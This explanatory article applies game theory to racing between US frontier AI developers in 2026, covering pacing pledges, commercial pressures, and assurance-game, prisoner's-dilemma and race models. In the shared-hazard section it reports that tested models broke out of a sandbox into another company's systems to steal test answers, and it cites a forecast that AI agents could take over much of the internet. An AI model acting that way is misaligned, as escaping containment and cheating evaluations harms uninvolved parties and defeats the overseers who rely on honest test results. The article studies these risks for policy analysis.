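# Racing between AI developers in the same country

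## What a domestic AI race is and who is in it

A domestic AI race is a contest between companies in the same country to build the most capable artificial intelligence before the others do. These companies develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models. Each has to decide how fast to go without knowing for certain what the others will do. The United States has several such companies. In 2026, the heads of most of them said in public that development should slow down, but their companies kept competing to be first.

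In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported its direction, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to pass a law, and Altman asked for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities.

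Yet AI developers released many new products that autumn. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI released two, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to *AI #196*, an issue of Mowshowitz's weekly AI newsletter. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

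One explanation is that the leaders do not mean what they say, or mean it because a slowdown would suit them. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large firms can afford and start-ups cannot. The other explanation is that the leaders are sincere, and each firm would slow down if the others did but will not do it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* takes this view. It also fits Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus for investors in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), which is that the company will let outside evaluators in on its own, but the rest of its pacing plan has to cover the whole industry.

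Public statements can't show which explanation is right, since an executive who wants to freeze the rankings and one who fears disaster would both ask for a rule that binds everyone. A firm's sacrifices before any such rule exists are better evidence. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026), and Anthropic put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Those delays are real, but we have only the companies' own accounts of how much the delays set them back.

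### The firms and what they compete for

Five firms matter most here. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, makes Gemini. The other two are Meta, which owns Facebook, and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which is now part of his rocket firm SpaceX. Microsoft also has its own models, but it matters here mainly as a supplier of computing power.

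The leader changes often. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, crediting its early focus on business customers, but warned that the lead could be fleeting because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own expansion. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed on top for long. Some firms also have more to lose than others. Google and Meta can fall back on advertising revenue, while Anthropic told investors that substantially all of its revenue came from its AI tools.

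Developers compete most visibly for customers, who move quickly to the newest models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before its prospectus came from models less than six months old. This suggests that a model's revenue falls quickly once a better one is on sale, although some of those customers would have stayed with the older models if Anthropic had released nothing new.

The firms need capital to buy computing power, and in June Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described a race to the stock market in which the first firm to list would have an advantage in securing chips, data centers and staff. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, nearly 13 years of sales at the pace of early 2026, and cancellable and planned contracts could nearly double that total. Most of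 these bills are fixed, whereas revenue rises and falls with use. Anthropic lists this mismatch among its risks, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A firm in that position pays for its servers whether or not it has a new model to sell, so delay costs it more than it would cost a firm with few commitments.

Companies are also racing to be first. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors, among the things they are racing towards. The first firm to reach it might then improve faster than its rivals and keep its lead permanently. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

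### Four terms from game theory

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Much of the later argument relies on only four terms. The first three come from game theory or the economics of contests, and the last comes from the study of risk.

A *best response* is the choice that benefits a firm most, given what it expects the other firms to choose. People at a concert make this kind of choice when deciding whether to stand. They need to stand to see the stage if the rows in front do, but if those rows stay seated, sitting is more comfortable and the view is just as good. Each person's choice also affects what the rows behind expect. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic influences other developers in this way, because its speed induces them to race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*,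 concedes part of the point when he writes that being ahead "accelerates the field".

A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices in which no firm can do better by changing only its own choice. This makes the situation stable, but it may still be bad for everyone in it. In a crowded restaurant, for example, people at each table talk loudly to hear each other over the rest. They would all hear better if every table spoke quietly, but if only one table does, its own conversation gets harder to hear.

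The *prize* is what a firm gains by arriving first rather than later. If the first newspaper to print a story earns $100,000 from it and the second earns $90,000, the prize is $10,000. The prize can therefore be small even in a huge market, if latecomers also do well. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, from People Matters, reports that OpenAI wants an industry in which many companies can succeed, rather than a race with a sole winner. The prize would be modest in such an industry, but it is enormous if Anthropic is right that it loses without recursive self-improvement. Neither statement is an estimate of the prize, since OpenAI was expressing a wish and Anthropic was warning investors.

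A *shared hazard* is a risk of disaster that any one firm's development creates and all firms bear. For example, a tenant who lights a barbecue on a wooden balcony puts the whole building at risk. He may consider the danger to his own flat, but he probably thinks less about the other forty. The hazard externality is the part of the risk that falls on his neighbors and that he doesn't take into account.

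A small example from AI occurred in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company, to steal the answers to the test (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The economic damage was slight. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of such agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Most of that damage would presumably fall on people who had never dealt with the developer. This is one executive's forecast, but the same logic applies to smaller hazards if they reach beyond the firm that creates them. Anthropic told investors that other firms may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that its own precautions cannot remove.

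### What counts as racing

Racing means developing as fast as possible, even if that reduces safety work or the time available for it. A racing firm might cut the testing of a new model from two months to two weeks, or release it while its safety staff still have open questions. It might also use nearly all its computing power to make models more capable and very little to find out whether they are safe. Pacing means limiting the speed of capability development so that safety work can keep up, and a pause takes this further by stopping capability development temporarily.

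A developer can speed up without racing. For example, a firm that discovers a cheaper way to train its models may go faster without dropping any tests. Google released four models in about five weeks, but it may have finished testing them well before the first release, so the pace alone doesn't show that it was racing. Outsiders can seldom tell, because developers keep much of what they learn from internal testing private.

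Racing also differs from ordinary competition on price and quality, which is common among AI developers. Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus model by 20% in September, and OpenAI cut the price of one of its leading models by 80% in July. The research company Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text with AI, at equal performance, has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. A firm that cuts its price bears the cost itself and its customers gain, but when it saves six weeks by testing less, its customers may not notice anything and some of the risk falls on people who have no dealings with the firm.

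Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat competition between AI developers as a market failure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review guided by more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries. They write that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against firms that put speed first. A developer that delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Since many of the harms fall on third parties, companies may also have too little reason to prevent them. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence on whether these work in the long run.

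The wording describes a possible trade-off and its direction, but doesn't estimate how much a given amount of competition would reduce safety. Anthropic acknowledges a trade-off in the same direction in its prospectus, where it says that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained rivals. But a prospectus lists nearly everything that could go wrong, so that statement is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

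### Why one country is enough

The domestic AI race does not depend on foreign competition. Arguments about AI races often turn to China, and Amodei gives the danger that authoritarian states build AI first as a reason against stopping altogether. But if every foreign developer closed, Anthropic would still have to pay for its servers and compete with OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and its customers could still switch to any of them. Each firm would still have to guess whether the other four meant to slow down.

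If Amodei is right, domestic rivals are also the closest ones. Freedom Bunker reports that he called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier firms are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead over a domestic rival, compared with an eighth to a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months.

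The most important difference between a race inside one country and a race between countries is that one legislature and one set of courts can bind all the firms in a domestic race. Congress could impose the same waiting period on all five companies on the same day, and federal courts could enforce it. Rival countries have no such authority above them. Amodei relies on this when he says that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". By the end of November, eleven weeks after his first essay, Congress had not used this power, though the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

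Antitrust law also limits what the firms can agree to do. A promise between rivals to delay their products could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against agreements that restrain competition. Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says that they will need government support. Such law addresses a real worry about competition, which critics of a slowdown share. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports their fear that a slowdown among the largest companies would strengthen them just as others try to catch up.

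The firms also have closer commercial ties than would be usual between hostile states. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceXAI, the current name of Musk's AI business, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. So one competitor in the race earns a large income from another's expansion. A firm that owns shares in a rival also gets part of the rival's gains, which ought to make beating it a little less attractive. The dependence is also a risk for Anthropic, which warns that cloud providers with their own models could favor those models in pricing or in access to computing capacity.

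The firms also recruit from the same pool. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including senior staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, signed a statement on pacing. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He gives no figures, and candidates who want the job have some reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for.

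## How a firm's choice depends on what it expects rivals to do

A firm that would like everyone to slow down can still have good reason to race. Its decision depends on what it would gain or lose under each combination of its own and its rivals' choices, and on how likely it thinks its rivals are to hold back. A game with two firms and two choices is enough to show how these factors combine.

### Two firms, two choices

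Suppose firms A and B each choose once, at the same time, between caution and racing. Points stand for everything a firm cares about, including profit, influence and its share of the harm from any disaster. The first number in each cell is A's points and the second is B's.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both firms are cautious, they share the market and test their models well, so each gets 4. If both race, they still share the market but run a higher risk, so each gets 2. If only one races, it takes most of the customers but bears the risk it creates, so it gets 3. The cautious firm gets 0 because it loses its customers and still bears that risk.

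If A is certain that B will be cautious, A should be cautious too, because caution earns it 4 and racing earns it 3. If A is certain that B will race, A should race, because racing earns it 2 and caution earns it 0. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one with both firms cautious and one with both racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, though any of them can leave to catch a hare.

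A is usually not certain what B will do. Let q be the probability that B is cautious. Caution then gives A an average of 4q points, and racing gives it 3q + 2(1 − q), which is 2 + q. Caution does at least as well as racing when q is at least two-thirds. If q is 60%, caution averages 2.4 points and racing 2.6, so A races even though its best outcome is for both firms to be cautious.

If the payoff from racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first firm to automate its research would keep its lead for good, racing gives A an average of 2 + 3q, while caution still gives 4q. Racing is now better for every possible q. Even if A is certain that B will hold back, racing gives 5 and caution gives 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only Nash equilibrium is for both firms to race. Each gets 2, although each would get 4 if both were cautious.

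The two games need different remedies. In the assurance game, evidence that the rival will be cautious is enough. If A is 60% sure that B will be cautious, and B then lets an outside inspector watch its training runs, A's confidence might rise to 80% and A would switch to caution without anyone paying or fining it. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would keep racing despite the same evidence, and only a change in the payoffs could stop it. For example, a fine of 1.5 points on any firm that races would make caution the better choice for A if it was at least 50% sure that B would be cautious, and a fine of more than 2 points would make caution better whatever B did.

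*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is about states, but its logic applies to firms too. It calls the assurance game a trust dilemma and suggests a conditional commitment, in which one player binds itself to be cautious if the other is. A firm in an assurance game has no reason to break this promise, since it does better by being cautious when its rival is. In the prisoner's dilemma, the firm would gain a point by breaking the promise, so a court or regulator would have to enforce it.

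### Which game the AI companies are playing

Axios calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma because a lab that slows down alone risks defeat, and the AI employees made a similar point in their July statement when they blamed "intense competitive pressure". But a firm that is cautious alone does worst in both games, so that risk doesn't show which one the companies are in. That depends on what a firm would do if its rivals really did slow down.

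At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). In June, Anthropic's essay on recursive self-improvement, *When AI builds itself*, said that the company expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers did so "in a verifiable manner", according to Lawfare. If these statements are sincere, the firms are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if the others do and to race if they don't.

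But a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to say the same things. In both games, a racing firm does better if its rival is cautious, getting 3 instead of 2 in the assurance game and 5 instead of 2 in the prisoner's dilemma. A firm that plans to race therefore gains from persuading its rivals to stop, and promising to stop too is an easy way to try.

How a firm responds to its rival can also change as the technology becomes more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, while further development raises the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When that risk is low compared with the extra profit, each firm keeps going whatever the other does, but when it is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops. So assuring each firm that the other will stop could fail to end the race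 at first but be enough to end it later.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know how large the risk is. Real firms may disagree about it, and then one could be ready to stop if its rival did while the other wanted to race regardless. In that case, evidence about the risk might encourage caution more than evidence about anyone's intentions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related objection to treating rivalry between states as a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing is against a state's own interest once it accounts for the dangers.

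### When there are several rivals

A frontier developer in the United States has at least four serious domestic rivals. Suppose that one racing firm is enough to remove the benefit of caution for the others. A cautious firm gets 4 points if all its rivals are cautious and 0 otherwise, while a racing firm gets 3 if all its rivals are cautious and 2 otherwise. Caution is still the better choice only if the probability is above two-thirds, but this is now the probability that every rival is cautious.

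If the rivals choose independently and are equally trustworthy, the firm has to multiply its confidence in each of them to get the chance that all will hold back. With two rivals, it needs to be about 82% sure of each, and with four, about 90%. If it were only two-thirds sure of each of the four, the chance that all would hold back would be about 20%.

One distrusted company can therefore undo much of the other firms' goodwill. After Anthropic called for a way to pause, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quoted a critic named Giansiracusa, who said there was no chance of a slowdown, even leaving China aside, because "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk has since publicly backed pacing, but the other firms' choices depend on how likely they think he is to act on it.

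Fudenberg and Koh study this kind of suspicion between two firms, each of which thinks the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low, rational firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing until disaster are both equilibria, which is worrying because firms with enough trust to stop could still keep racing. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

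Two of the assumptions behind the 90% figure may be too pessimistic. The first is that rivals choose independently, which they don't always do. If all four would respond to the same law, a firm needs to be only two-thirds sure that the government will enforce it. The second is that a single racer is enough to make caution the worse choice. One racer may do little damage, especially if it is far behind. If caution remained the better choice unless at least two of the four rivals raced, the required confidence in each would fall from about 90% to about 71%.

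### Beliefs about beliefs

A firm may also race because it thinks a rival doubts it. Suppose A and B are in the assurance game, and A knows that B would like both of them to be cautious but will hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that A will too. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is that sure, A can be only 60% sure that B will be cautious, so A races, even if B trusts A completely.

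The problem can continue through further steps. A may be confident that B trusts it, but worry that B doesn't know A is confident and will race to protect itself. Two firms that want the same thing can then race because they attribute doubts to each other that neither has.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that common knowledge can be critical for starting cooperation. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If Altman tells Amodei in a private call that he wants to slow down, Altman can't be sure that Amodei believed him, and Hassabis doesn't hear about it. A joint public statement removes some of that uncertainty, although it doesn't prove that the signatories mean it.

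Askell and colleagues point out that when one company visibly trusts another more, the other has reason to trust it more in return, and that distrust spreads in the same way. A misunderstanding could be enough to start a cycle of distrust. Suppose a lab releases a model early because its tests went quickly. If a rival assumes the lab skipped the tests and then cuts its own, the lab will see a competitor that really is cutting corners. Askell and colleagues suggest that some forgiveness is useful because it keeps a single mistake from setting off a lasting conflict.

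### Five factors that favor cooperation

All three of these researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. They identify five factors that make a company likelier to develop AI responsibly when its competitors face the same choice. One is trust, meaning confidence that the others will cooperate. The other four correspond to the four payoffs in the two-firm game. A change of one point in any of these payoffs lowers the confidence that the assurance game requires from two-thirds to one-half:

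| Factor | Change in the assurance game | Confidence needed for caution |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The firm becomes surer of its rival | 2/3, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside | Both cautious: 4 becomes 5 | 1/2 |
| Low exposure | Cautious alone: 0 becomes 1 | 1/2 |
| Low advantage | Racing alone: 3 becomes 2 | 1/2 |
| Shared downside | Both racing: 2 becomes 1 | 1/2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone yields 5, it matters more which payoff changes. Raising the payoff for being cautious alone by one point, or lowering the payoff for mutual racing by one point, doesn't help, because a firm facing a cautious rival would still choose 5 over 4. Caution becomes possible only if mutual caution yields more than racing alone, through a larger shared upside or a smaller advantage from racing alone. A two-point change in either one restores the two-thirds threshold. Askell and colleagues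 also conclude that the stag hunt is easier to solve, because any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse isn't true.

Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem in a way that covers both games. An older definition requires that each person do better by not cooperating *regardless* of what the others do, which describes the prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues require only that each person do better by not cooperating given what they *expect* the others to do. By this definition, two firms that would each willingly slow down if the other did still have a problem if neither expects the other to slow down.

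Fines, lawsuits and customers who pay less for unsafe products change a firm's payoffs by reducing the advantage of cutting corners. Askell and colleagues think this is probably why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They also recommend joint safety research and more openness about how AI companies develop their systems, which work partly by changing what firms expect their rivals to do.

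Askell and colleagues acknowledge limits to their analysis. Companies can be cautious to different degrees, and one may neglect safety without deciding to. It may also be unclear whether a rival has kept to an agreement. Their argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which may not be true if latecomers can copy the leader's work cheaply.

### A model in which firms copy what works

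Firms may also choose by copying others, without working out probabilities. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players copy those who do well. Two firms compete for a prize that takes a fixed number of development rounds to reach. A safe firm pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe firm skips them and moves at a higher speed, s. At s = 1.5, it finishes in two-thirds of the time a safe firm needs. But a firm that is always unsafe has a probability p_r of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has gained.

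Suppose that the prize is close and much larger than any income along the way. If half the prize, spread over the rounds a safe firm needs, counts as 1, each firm's average payoff per round is approximately:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Firm is unsafe** | 2s(1 − p_r) | s(1 − p_r) |

Two safe firms finish together and share the prize. An unsafe firm always beats a safe one, so it takes the whole prize if it avoids disaster. Two unsafe firms also share the prize. The speed s appears in the payoffs because Han and colleagues count gains per round, and the same prize is worth more per round if it arrives sooner.

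If s(1 − p_r) is less than 1, or equivalently p_r is greater than 1 − 1/s, the firms do better on average when all of them are safe, but they may not all choose to be. Han and colleagues simulate 100 players who tend to copy more successful ones and occasionally try something else at random. Safe behavior becomes more common than unsafe behavior if it would be the better choice against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which is true when p_r is greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

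These two boundaries create three regions. For s = 1.5, they are at 0.33 and 0.78:

| Probability of disaster | Better for the firms on average | What most firms end up doing | Effect of requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Loses the gains from speed |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe | Raises the average payoff |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe | Little or none |

Regulation therefore helps only in the middle region, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone. Most of this zone, where the probability of disaster is between 0.33 and 0.67, is a prisoner's dilemma, so a firm does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does. Above 0.67 it becomes an assurance game, but at first safety is worthwhile only if a firm is very confident that its rival will be safe too. At 0.70, the firm would have to be about 82% sure, so firms that copy each other still end up unsafe.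 Reassuring firms about their rivals could work in this narrow band, but in the rest of the zone the payoffs would have to change.

The zone is wider when cutting corners saves less time. If unsafe firms are only 10% faster, its boundaries are 0.09 and 0.70. Firms would then be better off playing safe even at fairly modest risks, but they still have a strong reason to cut corners because even a tiny lead wins the whole prize. The zone also widens with more competitors. With five firms and s = 1.5, the lower boundary stays at 0.33 but the upper one rises to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe firm that wins.

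Han and colleagues also include firms that start safe and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. This strategy hardly helps when the prize is close, because the rival is already ahead by the time the firm responds, and any lead is enough to win. Threats and repeated choices can matter more in other settings, such as the race in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where firms can change speed at any time.

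### When regulation helps and when it harms

The results change when the prize is so distant that firms care mostly about their income in each round. Safe firms then often win, especially if customers are likely to find out about unsafe products and avoid them. If the market is worth 4 points a round, precautions cost 1 and unsafe firms have a 50% chance of being exposed each round, safe behavior wins out at any level of risk (p_r). But when p_r is below 0.33, the firms would earn more on average if all of them were unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases, and that less monitoring could improve welfare.

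Penalties can also backfire when the prize is close. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe firms that can punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, for example by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them, but that slow themselves in the process. If a safe firm is willing to stop both its own progress and its rival's, and the prize is large enough, safe development prevails throughout the dilemma zone. But punishment can hold back development where speed would have been better for the firms. Rewarding safe firms, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, avoids that problem in some of the cases studied.

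Unsafe behavior also depends on who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated races in which a few players had many competitors and most had only a few. Unsafe behavior became much less common, which reduced the need for regulation. Giving every player the same small number of competitors made almost no difference. The five leading American developers all compete with one another, so their race is closer to the original model than to these uneven networks.

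The policy advice depends heavily on Han and colleagues' measure of welfare, which averages the developers' payoffs and leaves out everyone else. With a disaster probability of 0.20 and s = 1.5, two unsafe firms each get 1.2 on average instead of 1, so a safety requirement appears to do harm. But if the risks are independent, at least one of the two firms has a disaster in 36% of races. The harm to customers or bystanders could easily outweigh the firms' gains.

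Counting gains per round also favors speed, because it assumes that a firm that finishes early can use the time it saves just as profitably. If the prize can be won only once and firms lose nothing by waiting, two unsafe firms get the same half-prize as two safe ones but risk losing it, so the region in which unsafe development is better for the firms disappears.

### If a disaster strikes everyone

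The model's most questionable assumption for advanced AI is that a disaster strikes only the unsafe firm. Later experiments with versions of this race, such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), also make this assumption. Han and colleagues tested it by making a safe firm lose some or all of its payoff when its unsafe rival has a disaster. The two boundaries didn't move when the prize was close, and Han and colleagues concluded that their results were robust.

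This test is weaker than it seems because a safe firm with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left to lose in a disaster. The test also doesn't cover the case where both firms are unsafe. In that case, each firm still survives with probability 1 − p_r, as if its rival's disaster couldn't harm it.

If a disaster at either firm ruined both, two unsafe firms would keep their gains only if neither had one. With independent risks, each firm's payoff would fall from s(1 − p_r) to s(1 − p_r)². For s = 1.5, the range of risk in which firms race against their common interest would shift from between 0.33 and 0.78 to between about 0.18 and 0.71. Firms would become careful at a slightly lower risk than before, but the range would be wider.

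Whether the risk is private or shared can reverse the policy advice. At a disaster probability of 0.25, two unsafe firms get about 1.13 each if the risk is private, so requiring safety makes them worse off. If the risk is shared, they get about 0.84 each, so requiring safety makes them better off. The firms race in both cases, so a regulator couldn't tell from their behavior whether the requirement would help them.

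## Why a prize for being first lowers safety, and what more rivals do

A developer can cut its safety work by a little or a lot. It might skip one test, or shorten all of them by a week, if it thinks the time saved is worth the added danger. How much it cuts depends on how much it wants to be first, how many rivals it has and how close they are.

### A race that a careless team can win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a short technical report that several later papers build on. In their model, teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, stands for its talent, money and computing power, and is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).

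Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level (c − s), and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. For example, a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.2. It loses to a less capable team with a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.1, which scores 0.4.

After that, only the winner's safety matters, because it equals the chance of avoiding disaster. If the winner chose 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90%. A disaster gives every team 0. If the winner avoids disaster, it gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At e = 0.4, it finds a rival's safe victory 40% as bad as a disaster, and at e = 1, just as bad.

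For a company, enmity may not be hatred but just the prize for being first, measured against what the company would lose in a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) points out that besides the end of humanity, the model would also fit an accident that led to a complete ban on the technology, since all the firms would lose their gains.

The size of µ determines how much a team can gain by reducing safety. If µ is 0.1, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by giving up just over 0.1 of safety. If µ is 5, a weak team will usually lose even if it takes no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks saves little time.

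### When everyone knows who is ahead

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up, and enmity is 0.8. The leader would like to be completely safe, but that would make it easy for the runner-up to win.

If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up can win by choosing slightly less than s − 0.2. Winning is then worth about s − 0.2 to the runner-up, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − 0.8)s, or 0.2s. The runner-up therefore has no reason to undercut the leader if s − 0.2 is at most 0.2s, meaning s is at most 0.25.

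If the leader's safety level is 0.5, for example, the runner-up could win with a level just below 0.3 and get almost 0.3, but would get only 0.1 by letting the leader win. If the leader's level is 0.25, the runner-up gets 0.05 either way. For any lead, the same steps give a maximum safety level of lead/e, or complete safety if the lead is larger than e, which matches the paper's result.

A leader in this position chooses a safety level of 0.25, which means accepting a 75% chance of disaster. The chance could be as high as 80%, because if both teams choose at the same moment, any safety level from 0.2 to 0.25 can be an equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues use the safest of these levels. If enmity were 0.4 instead of 0.8, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.5.

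More rivals make the race more dangerous here because the leader is likely to have a smaller lead. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is µ/(n + 1). If µ is 0.6, the average lead is 0.2 with two teams and 0.1 with five. At an enmity of 0.8, the winner's average safety then falls from 0.25 to 0.125, even though no team has become more hostile or reckless.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

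Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

All n teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, d, its score rises by d and its chance of winning rises by about d/µ. A safe outcome is worth e more to the team if it wins than if a rival does, and the winner avoids disaster with probability s, so winning instead of losing is worth es. The team therefore gains about des/µ by cutting safety.

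Cutting safety also makes the team more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Its chance of winning is 1/n, so the expected loss is about d/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals this loss, at s = µ/(ne), which again matches the paper. If µ is at least ne, they choose complete safety.

For µ = 1, this gives the following safety levels:

| Number of teams | Enmity of 0.4 | Enmity of 0.8 |
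|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Safety falls as the number of teams rises because a team's precautions only matter if it wins. A team wins half the time when there are two teams and a tenth of the time when there are ten, but a small cut in precautions raises its chance of winning by the same amount in both cases.

As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take risks and strong ones don't, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be a weak one. If capability matters a lot (µ = 5) and enmity is 0.5, the paper's formula gives a 3% risk with two teams and 1.3% with five. When capability matters less (µ = 1), the risk instead rises from 56% to 72%.

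### Why a firm that dreads disaster still cuts safety

Suppose five firms each consider a disaster ten times as bad as losing to a safe rival, so enmity is only 0.1. The firms are close in ability (µ = 0.25), and none of them knows who is ahead.

If all five firms are completely safe, each gets an average payoff of 0.92. Suppose one firm then lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99. Its chance of winning rises from 20% to about 24%. Because winning is worth 0.1 more than losing, this raises its average payoff by about 0.004. The firm also takes on a 1% risk of disaster if it wins, which lowers that payoff by about 0.0024. It therefore gains by cutting safety, even if it cares far more about avoiding disaster than about winning.

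The other firms reason the same way and keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5. By then, each firm's average payoff has fallen to 0.46, half of what it was at the start. But no firm can do better by returning to complete safety alone. It would be certain to lose the race to a rival with a 50% chance of causing a disaster, so it would get only 0.45.

With these numbers, the firms stop racing and choose complete safety if they consider a disaster at least 20 times as bad as losing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which is mainly about states, concludes instead that making a disaster worse doesn't deter anyone if it hurts every player equally, because the harm cancels out when each player compares acting now with waiting. That can only be true if a player's own choice has almost no effect on the risk. In the Armstrong model, a firm's precautions do affect the risk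 whenever it wins, so fear of a disaster still has some influence.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

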